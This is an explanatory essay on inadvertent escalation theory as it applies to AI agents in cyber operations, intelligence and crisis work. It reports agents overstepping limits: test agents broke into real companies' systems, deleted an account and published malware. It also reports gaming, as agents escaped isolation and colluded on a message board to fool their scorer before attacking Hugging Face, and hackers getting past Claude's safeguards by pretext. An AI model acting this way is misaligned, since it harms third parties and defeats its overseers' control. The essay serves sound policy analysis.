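# Inadvertent escalation when AI agents act in cyber operations and international crises

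## What is inadvertent escalation, and what changes when an AI agent can act?

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side widens or intensifies a conflict through a deliberate act that it did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. For example, a state may hunt submarines, move aircraft or shut down a hostile computer and regard the step as routine or defensive, while its rival sees it as the start of a different kind of conflict. American security scholars developed the idea during the Cold War, when they feared that a conventional war in Europe could turn nuclear without anyone in Washington or Moscow intending it. Later writers applied the idea to cyber operations and then to artificial intelligence.

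Governments can now delegate tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to plan and carry out a series of actions without approval for each step. This raises the question of inadvertent escalation in a new form. A ministry might use an agent to defend its networks, sift intelligence or draft messages to a rival during a crisis. Some of the agent's actions will affect foreign states, whose leaders will have to interpret them. The Cold War theory of inadvertent escalation dealt with generals and ministers, and how much of it applies to AI agents depends first on how it defines its terms.

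### Thresholds, firebreaks and Kahn's ladder

The usual definition of escalation comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The US Air Force commissioned the study after a 2004 war game escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More violence therefore counts as escalation only if at least one side sees a change in kind, even if the side that acted does not.

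A threshold is a point past which a state treats a conflict as a different kind of conflict. Some thresholds, such as borders, are public, but others exist for only one side. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target in western Bosnia purely because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. It is harder still to anticipate a threshold that a government does not know it has until someone crosses it. RAND doubted that American analysts could predict how their own government would react to the deliberate destruction of US satellites.

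A firebreak is a widely recognised threshold at which states tend to stop escalating, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. Firebreaks can change over time. Unrestricted submarine warfare caused a sensation in the First World War but hardly counted as escalation in the Second, while using nuclear weapons became far more daunting after 1945 than it had been for the Americans who ordered their use that year. Cyber operations have no comparably clear firebreak. Herbert Lin, in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012), contrasted their inherent ambiguity with a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable.

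The best-known model of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn drew in *On Escalation* (1965, reissued 2010). The rungs fall into seven groups. The lowest, "subcrisis manoeuvring", consists of diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. The ladder then climbs through traditional and intense crises, crosses the nuclear threshold and ends in "spasm or insensate war". More than half the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. In 1960 Kahn had written as though nobody could control escalation. According to Prospect magazine, the Cuban Missile Crisis then suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses that Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thought and warned against using it as a rigid template.

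RAND criticized the ladder metaphor for two reasons. A ladder puts every act in a single order, but it is unclear whether the first conventional bombing of a city ranks above or below the first gas attack on a military target. Climbing a ladder also takes effort, whereas states often escalate without trying to. RAND preferred to compare escalation to crossing a steep mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom, where one bad foothold can cause a fall.

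### Four types of escalation

RAND sorted the ways of falling, and of jumping, by what the actor meant.

A state escalates deliberately when it recognises that an act will or may cross a threshold and goes ahead. It may want a direct military gain or to signal that worse will follow.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a deliberate action escalates a conflict in a way the actor did not intend. The Korean War is the classic example. In 1950 United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and continued north. Washington considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, but it did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had not understood. Chinese troops entered the war, which continued for more than two years.

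Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. RAND also classified as accidental the cases in which soldiers act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, because they misunderstood or disregarded an order, and including these cases matters a good deal when software takes the action.

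Lin added a fourth type, catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets two states against each other. Party C attacks A and makes the attack appear to come from B. A then retaliates against B, which believes the retaliation is an unprovoked attack. This is easier to do with cyber operations than with bombs because cyber operations are anonymous.

The distinction between the types matters because each has a different remedy. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they cannot deter a rival from escalating unknowingly. A state can guard against inadvertent escalation by finding out where the other side's thresholds lie and making its own clear. It can guard against accidents with reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and training. RAND conceded that these are ideal types, which can overlap in practice. For instance, a deliberate counter-attack in response to a false report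 of an attack is partly accidental.

### Posen's theory and the northern flank

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the standard theory of inadvertent escalation in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). He wanted to explain the pressure to use nuclear weapons that arises naturally from conventional fighting, rather than from mindless accident or anyone wanting nuclear war. He identified three causes of this pressure.

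In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another and provoke a response. Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, so a rival cannot tell a state's intentions from its weapons and, out of caution, tends to assume the worst. A nuclear-armed state worries most about its second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and let it retaliate.

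Offensive operations then bring the enemy close to those forces. Armies and navies exist to win wars, tend to favour attacking, and resist civilian restraint. They may strike something vital to the other side for sound tactical reasons, without orders to threaten its nuclear weapons. *Pathways to Disaster* (Van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs, 2023), a study of Russia's war against Ukraine, traces this cause of escalation to the military organisations themselves, which also compete with one another for roles and money.

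The third cause is the fog of war. Fighting destroys sensors and communications, so leaders can no longer tell a limited attack from the start of an unlimited one. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy hunted Soviet submarines as part of its blockade. Officers aboard one of them, B-59, thought the attacks were part of an American first strike and, according to van Hooft and colleagues, almost launched the boat's nuclear weapons.

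Together these produce crisis instability, the pressure to strike first for fear of losing one's forces to the other side's strike. Drawing on the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton, Van Hooft and colleagues add a fourth cause, entanglement, in which nuclear and non-nuclear operations increasingly depend on the same systems.

Posen's test case was NATO's northern flank. By the 1980s the Soviet Union kept missile submarines, a large part of its second-strike reserve, in the Barents Sea off its Arctic coast, protected by ships and attack submarines. If a conventional war broke out, the US Navy planned to send its own attack submarines into those waters. One purpose was defensive, to keep the Soviet fleet busy guarding the Barents so that it could not sink convoys in the Atlantic. Meanwhile, NATO air forces would be suppressing Soviet air-defence radars. Soviet leaders would see their early-warning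 system failing while they lost the safest part of their nuclear arsenal one submarine at a time. Because a disarming nuclear attack might begin the same way, they might have used nuclear weapons while they still could, or fired a few as a warning to back off.

Posen returned to the case in an interview with Dmitry Filipoff, *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans*. He pointed out that NATO's declared policy was to prolong the conventional phase of a war, but the naval plan turned that phase into the first stage of an attack on nuclear forces. He would have relied on the anti-submarine barriers between the Soviet bases and the Atlantic and held the offensive in reserve. He worried most that the Navy would have a tactical reason to surge north during a crisis, before any war had begun, because missile submarines are easiest to trail as they leave port.

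Bradford Dismukes defended the Navy's position in *Strategic ASW And The Conventional Defense Of Europe* (1987), written at the Center for Naval Analyses, by arguing that hunting submarines is slow. Soviet planners measured the missile threat to their land-based forces in minutes, but they would lose submarines over at least tens of days, which left time to establish where the losses came from and consider a reply. This argument addresses the fog of war but does less to address the security dilemma, since a leader with weeks to think may still conclude that he is losing his last reserve. Dismukes wanted the Soviets to feel that loss, because the leverage he hoped for in peace negotiations depended on it. He also admitted that it is hard to predict how statesmen would act in such a position.

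No war settled the dispute. "Fortunately we never ran the experiment," Posen told Filipoff. Historical sceptics argue more broadly that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, as an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies observes. That is a fair warning against loose talk of stumbling into war, but Posen's subject is broader than wars that nobody authorised. Mao authorised China's entry into the Korean War, for example, but the escalation was inadvertent for the Americans, who had authorised an advance without expecting China to intervene in response.

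### What an AI agent is allowed to do

States delegated dangerous decisions long before AI. Delegated authority is permission, given in advance, to take a class of actions without asking again. It is called predelegation when it covers the use of force and a government grants it to subordinates or machines before a crisis. A submarine captain out of radio contact may have this authority, as may an automatic gun that shoots at incoming missiles.

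Conventional automation follows rules that its owner can read. A firewall that blocks traffic from listed addresses will do only that, and a lawyer or a diplomat can review the list beforehand. An agent receives a goal, some tools and some limits, and works out the steps itself. If it is told to stop an intrusion, it may change passwords, isolate a machine, trace the traffic abroad, or try something its owner had not thought of. Nobody has a full list of the steps it might take, so nobody can check each one in advance against a foreign state's thresholds.

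People can stay involved in an AI agent's actions in two ways. With a human "in the loop", as military writers call it, a person must approve each action of a given kind. The agent might propose to disable a server, and nothing happens until an officer agrees. With a human "on the loop", the agent acts while the officer watches a log or a screen and can step in to stop it. If the officer is asleep, busy or unsure, the server stays up when approval is required but goes down under supervision alone. Many arrangements mix the two, requiring approval for a few grave actions and supervision for the rest. It then matters a great deal whether the agent's next step counts as grave, and who or what decides that.

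### The disabled server

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to guard its logistics network. During a dispute with a rival state, the agent detects an intruder copying files. It traces the traffic to a server on the rival's territory and disables that server, which ends the intrusion. The next morning, the rival's government declares that it has been attacked. Which type of escalation this is depends on why it happened.

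| What lay behind the shutdown | Type | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The minister ordered it as a show of force. | Deliberate | The rival deters the minister with the prospect of a costly reply. |
| The agent's orders allowed it to disable any attacking machine. The owner did not know that the rival treats damage to this server as an act of war. | Inadvertent | Each side learns the other's thresholds and states its own. |
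| The agent tried to block the traffic at home, and a faulty tool sent a shutdown command abroad. | Accidental | Engineers repair and test the equipment. |
| The agent's orders confined it to the ministry's own network. When blocking failed, it logged in to the server with a password it had found and shut it down. | Accidental, by RAND's rule for subordinates | Commanders tighten rules, training and discipline. |

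The escalation could also be catalytic, if a third state routed its intrusion through the server hoping to start a quarrel between the other two.

Existing theory covers the first case, because the agent is the minister's instrument, as a missile would be. It fits the other cases less well, because the type of escalation depends on what a person intended and what he expected the other side to think.

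Inadvertent escalation requires a deliberate act and a mistaken expectation. When an AI agent shuts down a server within its orders, the official who wrote those orders acted deliberately, perhaps months earlier and with no particular server or crisis in mind. But the official had no expectation about this shutdown, right or wrong. The best way to preserve the category seems to be to treat the grant of authority as the deliberate act. This keeps responsibility with people and identifies the moment when someone could have asked about thresholds. The drawback is that one authorization then covers thousands of possible acts, some harmless and some not. RAND described something similar when it noted that a policy can be harmless in itself and still make escalatory accidents more likely.

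An agent that goes beyond its orders is even harder to fit into the scheme. With soldiers, anyone can tell a jammed gun from a disobedient gunner. In the last row of the table, no component failed, but the agent pursued its assigned goal by means it had no permission to use. Calling that a malfunction suggests a bug that an engineer can find and fix, but the same tendency may reappear later with a different tool. "Disobedience" is a word for people, whose reasons can be investigated. A commission of inquiry can ask an officer what he thought he was doing and test his answer against his record and his interests. An agent can also give reasons, but it is hard to establish whether they describe what actually led to the action.

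The line between those two cases can be unclear. An order to "stop the intrusion by all available means" might or might not permit action against a machine abroad. A cautious officer would call a superior to check, but an agent with delegated authority may act on one reading without asking. Its owner may not know afterwards whether it followed its orders.

The rival knows none of this. It knows only that a server is down and who might be responsible. If the agent's owner says the agent malfunctioned, the rival can't take that as proof, because the owner would say so whether or not it was true. Before such agents existed, Lin pointed out that when a state counter-attacks in the name of active defence, the other side may not believe it is acting in self-defence, even if it is.

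### Johnson's application of Posen to AI

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, made the fullest early attempt to apply this theory to AI. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), he examined how AI affects each of Posen's three causes.

On the security dilemma, Johnson argued that digital systems speed up the cycle of action and reaction, leaving less time to calm things down. He also pointed to the capability/vulnerability paradox: armed forces that depend on data networks are strong only while the networks work, so an enemy has a reason to attack the networks early, and the state that relies on them has a reason to strike first. On the fog of war, he expected information to become more plentiful but less reliable, with AI tools letting even small groups spread false reports of a nuclear detonation or of missiles leaving their garrison. On offensive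 doctrine, he pointed to AI that helps conventional forces find mobile missile launchers and submarines. Such a capability can be dangerous even if it doesn't work, because a rival only has to believe that it does to feel "use it or lose it" pressure over its own weapons. Johnson concluded that AI adds new rungs to Kahn's escalation ladder and shortcuts between the old ones, and makes it easier for a state to misjudge which rung its opponent is on.

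Nearly all of that is an argument from Posen's theory and some assumed properties of AI to a conclusion about risk, and the conclusion is only as sound as the theory and the assumptions. The factual material consists mainly of illustrations, and the two most striking don't involve an AI agent. One is the mistaken alert in 2018 that told people in Hawaii to expect a ballistic missile. The other is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when false reports and doctored images spread on social media after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. In the article, Johnson writes that the disinformation prompted calls for retaliation. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he makes the much stronger claim that the resulting rhetoric led to the retaliation itself. In neither text does he compare the crisis with earlier ones between the two states in which social media played no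 part. Johnson acknowledges that the effect of such techniques on the fog of war in a nuclear crisis is "empirically untested".

His strongest evidence is about how Chinese analysts perceive American military AI. He reports that they tend to think it is more capable than open sources show, and that they often cite outdated or inaccurate projections. This matters if escalation depends on what the other side believes, though analysts' writings are an uncertain guide to what leaders would do under pressure.

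In Johnson's argument, AI mostly improves the sensors, missiles and propaganda that people use. An agent goes further because it chooses its own steps. All three of Posen's causes are present in the case of the disabled server: the rival sees an attack where the owner meant defence, the orders allow action on foreign soil, and the logs do not show who was behind the intrusion. The same causes would be present if a human operator had typed the commands, but the operator would have had a chance to consider how the rival would react and to ask a superior. Under delegated authority, whoever drafts the orders has to consider the rival's reaction in advance, and has to foresee thresholds that the rival itself may not yet have settled.

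## What authority do AI agents already have in cyber operations, intelligence and crisis work?

By late 2026, hackers linked to China had used AI agents to break into government networks abroad, and the US Army had agents searching the Pentagon's own networks for intruders. American forces had also used AI to help select bombing targets in Iran. As far as outsiders can tell, people chose the goals and made the main decisions in all these cases. No government has acknowledged letting an agent attack a foreign network unsupervised, although the US Army has asked contractors for software that could carry out such attacks with very little supervision.

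Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, describe three degrees of human involvement in an AI-assisted cyber attack. The AI may only advise, for example by helping a hacker write a tool that the hacker then launches. It may act under supervision, with a human in the loop. Or it may act alone once the hacker has given it a goal and started it. In the table below, supervision is "loose" when a person approves only a few important decisions.

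| Case | What people decide | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using the Claude model, 2025 | Targets, and the move from one stage to the next | Acts under loose supervision |
| Chinese-linked espionage using the Artex tool, 2026 | Targets and general direction | Acts under loose supervision |
| ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned US Army attack tool | The target, and perhaps little else | Would act largely alone (in development) |
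| US Army agents searching Pentagon networks | All decisions about risk | Acts under supervision |
| Project Griffin, a US Army pilot for automated defence | Unsettled | Meant to act under supervision, possibly alone in a conflict |
| MonsterMind, an alleged US retaliation system, 2014 | Nothing once it was running | Would have acted alone (unconfirmed) |
| Maven, a US targeting system | What to strike | Advises |
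| Chatbots in ministries and command staffs | What to send or sign | Advises |

### Espionage by agents

State hackers first used language models as assistants. Saito and colleagues cite Microsoft's finding that a Russian military intelligence unit used such models to write scripts and to research satellite communications and radar imaging relevant to Ukraine's forces.

In September 2025, the American AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model to run most of an espionage campaign. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The hackers used Claude to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. To get past the model's safeguards, they pretended to be a security firm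 testing its clients' defences.

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, writing code to exploit weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sorting the data it found. People intervened at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, such as to approve the move from scanning to attack or to decide what to steal. They also had to check the results, because the model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. People still made the decisions most likely to matter to a foreign government, such as whom to attack.

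In *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) see the campaign as part of a shift from AI that assists human attackers to AI that increasingly acts as the attacker. They concede that the most advanced systems still struggle with long-term planning and recovering from errors. They also note that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people controlled some 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety each. When so few people run so many agents, it becomes hard to trace who is responsible for what an agent does.

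Hackers soon used AI agents for espionage too. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), a Chinese engineer released Artex in the summer of 2026 as a tool for cyber defence, and hackers adapted it for attack. Artex organises a team of agents but has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to outside models. According to *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), the security company CrowdStrike saw one Chinese state-backed group use Artex to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in eleven days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, defence and intelligence agencies, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, and American companies in the nuclear and semiconductor industries.

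It is less clear how far the hackers got. CrowdStrike judged that about 70 per cent of the targets, or roughly 140, were compromised, but it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that investigators confirmed further activity by the intruders after they gained access at nine organisations.

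In the campaign, a human operator directed a hierarchy of agents that shared information and changed course when a defence blocked them (Trent, 2026, *ARTEX at Scale*). But the operator can't have supervised the agents closely. CrowdStrike told Kapko that hackers working by hand typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500. At that rate, an operator who tried to read every command would have less than two and a half seconds for each.

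American officials now think that Chinese-linked hackers using Artex also breached systems used by the CIA and the FBI, though Constantin notes that the significance of these breaches is unclear. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists a Russian-aligned campaign against more than 20 organisations among the operations that Anthropic disrupted. The hackers in these cases were all after information. States spy on one another constantly and rarely treat it as an act of war, so the cases are better evidence of what agents can do than of how a government would react if an agent destroyed something.

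### ECHOTRIBBLE

US Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, has sought AI agents that can find their own way through a network and "neutralize" targets there. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, describes this programme, called ECHOTRIBBLE, using documents that the command circulated to possible contractors. The command told them that the programme was mainly for offensive missions and that neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

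*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army's public requirements for the software state that it "must operate with minimal human oversight" and work on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Slides from an event for companies in June give an example in which the software lands on a laptop, finds the other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself to suit an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

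The air-gap requirement matters more than the phrase about oversight, because once software is inside a network with no outside connection, its owners will usually be unable to approve its next step or call it back. Any supervision has to happen before launch, when someone delegates authority to the software by deciding what it may do and to which machines.

As far as is publicly known, ECHOTRIBBLE, Army Cyber Command's planned system of autonomous AI agents, does not yet exist as a working weapon. Companies submitted 65 proposals, five firms presented theirs, and on 8 October 2026 the Army chose one, with a contract to follow. The slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work, which is hard to reconcile with choosing a bidder in October. *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), Bot Mutiny's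 summary of Biddle's article, reports that Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent inadvertent damage.

The plan seems to conflict with public statements by US Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above the Army's command. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," though the command was testing different amounts of oversight (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). The plan is compatible with his statement if one approval at launch counts as keeping a human in the loop, but his assurance would then be much weaker than it sounds.

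Novotny also said that existing military rules cover the risk of hitting hospitals or schools. Those rules are meant to protect civilians, but an agent could follow them and still disable a military system whose loss the other side would see as the start of a different kind of war.

### Defending one's own network and hitting back

In cyber defence, containment means limiting the damage after an intruder gets in, for example by cutting an infected computer off from the network, locking a user's account or blocking traffic from a suspicious address. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) explains what agents add to rule-based security software. An agent can remember earlier events, extend its search from one suspicious machine to related users and devices, fetch more records and begin containment almost at once. The survey also warns that systems become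 harder to predict and audit as their autonomy grows.

The US Army already uses AI agents on the Pentagon's network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, said in August 2026 that his command had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the network every day (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*). People assign and oversee the missions. Eubank said that humans were responsible for all decisions about risk and that the Army had not "turned any agents loose" to take risks on their own behalf.

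Project Griffin, an Army pilot programme, may go further. DefenseScoop reported that its agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions, because human analysts cannot keep up with the volume. An official quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, described agents responding autonomously "in conjunction with a human operator". The project came out of a wargame set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had turned into a cyber war and an enemy's AI was attacking faster than people could respond. An official quoted by Breaking Defense suggested that the Army might accept a different level of risk in a conflict than in peacetime. That implies an agent's authority could grow during a crisis, when a mistake would be hardest to explain to a rival.

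As long as these agents stay within the Army's network, their mistakes mainly harm the Army. If an agent locks out the wrong user or shuts down a healthy server, the Army can usually undo the damage, and no foreign government has to work out what the action meant. These protections are absent when an agent acts in someone else's network. The machine may belong to a hospital or a company that does not know hackers are using it, and it may be in a third country. The defender cannot easily see what else depends on the machine, and a foreign government may interpret the action as an attack, as in the case of the disabled server.

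The best-known proposal to automate that second kind of action is MonsterMind. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, described it in *The Most Wanted Man in the World*, James Bamford's August 2014 Wired profile of him. Snowden said the system was under development and would watch internet traffic for the patterns of a foreign cyber attack and block the attack before it entered the country. It would also be able to strike back with no person involved.

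Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where they are. Someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the American system might then hit a Russian hospital. This is Lin's catalytic escalation, except that the third party has to deceive only a machine. The account rests on Snowden's word. The NSA has not confirmed that it built MonsterMind, and it is unclear whether the retaliation component got past the planning stage. Still, the idea shows that people were tempted to automate retaliation before language models existed, since it required only pattern-matching software and an owner willing to let it strike back.

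### Intelligence and the choice of targets

In intelligence work, AI mostly advises. The Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, uses agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders targeting options "within seconds". The Pentagon stressed in its announcement, quoted in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), that the network does not select or strike targets on its own. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a larger role for AI. It recommends replacing today's large military staffs with smaller ones in which agents combine intelligence, assess threats and recommend actions.

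Maven, a system that the American company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, has the best-documented wartime record. It gathers intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and rank targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

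AI's role in that strike is still disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

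These explanations involve different failures. If the military's records wrongly listed the school as a target, a human analyst using the same records could have made the same mistake. AI may then have contributed only by producing targets so quickly that officers checked each one less carefully. If Maven picked out the building or gave too little weight to signs that it was a school, the software contributed more. No published evidence shows which happened. A person could have approved the strike in either case, so human approval does not show that anyone had time to question the software's recommendation.

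### Crisis communication

There is little public evidence about AI in crisis diplomacy. US State Department staff use an internal chatbot, StateChat, to draft, translate and summarise documents. Defense One (2026) reported on WarClaw, a military agent whose maker says it interprets intelligence reports and drafts documents and briefings. According to The Washington Times (2026), two executives of Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, wrote that national security staff were mainly using language models to summarise emails and draft memos. The executives were arguing for more ambitious systems, so they had a reason to play down existing ones, but nothing on the public record contradicts their account.

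The evidence about the rules for such tools is weaker. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* relays an unnamed official's account of guidance that came with a Pentagon chatbot. Under that guidance, staff were not to use generative AI for decisions about attribution, targeting or threats without human validation. The official thought a quick glance at the answer might satisfy the rule.

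No government is known to have let an AI agent autonomously negotiate with a rival or send messages to one during a crisis. This is only moderately reassuring, because governments keep their crisis messages and drafts secret. A model can also influence a crisis without sending anything. For example, a minister who reads a model's summary of a rival's speech may miss a sentence that the summary left out.

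### Who may authorise what

The firmest public promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither statement. The 2022 promise is broader because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision. The 2024 statement does not rule out having an AI system assess a suspected attack, provided that a person decides how to respond.

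The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, exempts cyber systems. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. The exemption dates from the original directive of 2012, and the January 2023 revision kept it for "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive therefore doesn't require senior review of a cyber capability such as ECHOTRIBBLE, though it may require one for an armed drone that chooses its own targets.

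Other rules determine who may order an American cyber attack. President Barack Obama's 2012 directive, which Snowden later leaked, required the president's specific approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. Those consequences included serious retaliation against the United States, so the president had to consider escalation before such an operation began. President Donald Trump replaced the directive in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. The memorandum is classified, but Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it lets the president delegate well-defined authority to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. CyberScoop reported in 2022 that Biden was set to leave most of that authority in place. Under federal law, the defence secretary must notify Congress of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours,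 so legislators can object only afterwards.

Nothing public shows how much of this authority a commander may pass on to an agent. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army's cyber institute judge in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that the governance needed for responsible use remains underdeveloped. Saito and colleagues argue that responsibility depends on how much of an operation a person had decided when launching the system. That person might have specified a server and a permitted method, or only a broad goal. They found that none of the existing technical schemes for governing AI records this information. After an incident, investigators might therefore be able to name the officer who started the agent but not establish what that officer had decided.

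## Have AI agents gone beyond what they were told to do?

Yes, though the known cases arose in tests. During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' computer systems that nobody had chosen as targets. The developers, or testers working with them, were measuring how well the models could hack. A common test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which testers hide secret information on a machine and the agent has to break in and find it. The machine and its supposed owner are fictional, but in these cases the agents attacked real companies' systems.

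### Four intrusions by Claude models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and published a much longer analysis. An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the tests. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models therefore broke no explicit rule when they did things Anthropic did not want.

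In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but its command to quit failed because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. In its written reasoning, it almost always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

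Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, a fictional company, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It obtained several hundred rows of the company's data and, in one run, deleted a user's account.

A test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model checked whether the internet around it was real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and broke into another company's systems. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

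Anthropic considers the incident with Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published malicious software in a public repository, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new software. The model used credentials from one of those systems to enter the firm's database. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that everything was simulated.

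The repository's own security systems removed the software within an hour, but Anthropic learned of its models' part in these intrusions only by reading old logs. It began that review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and the next day found the first three cases, the earliest from April. By 30 July, it had contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic did not find the January case until August.

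### Hundreds of agents against Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hard hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both barriers and built a shared message board, where they looked for ways to fool the software that scored their answers. This led them to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

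Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Unlike Mythos 5, these agents did not think the target was a simulation. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research.

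OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated over harming real systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no power to grant it. Other agents refused to take part.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They gained nothing from this because OpenAI's scoring software did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

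Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days after the agents had entered its systems. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. One OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June also led staff to the agents' activity, but they decided that the test did not need to stop.

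### The British, Meta and Google cases

The *Incident Report* published on 4 August by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

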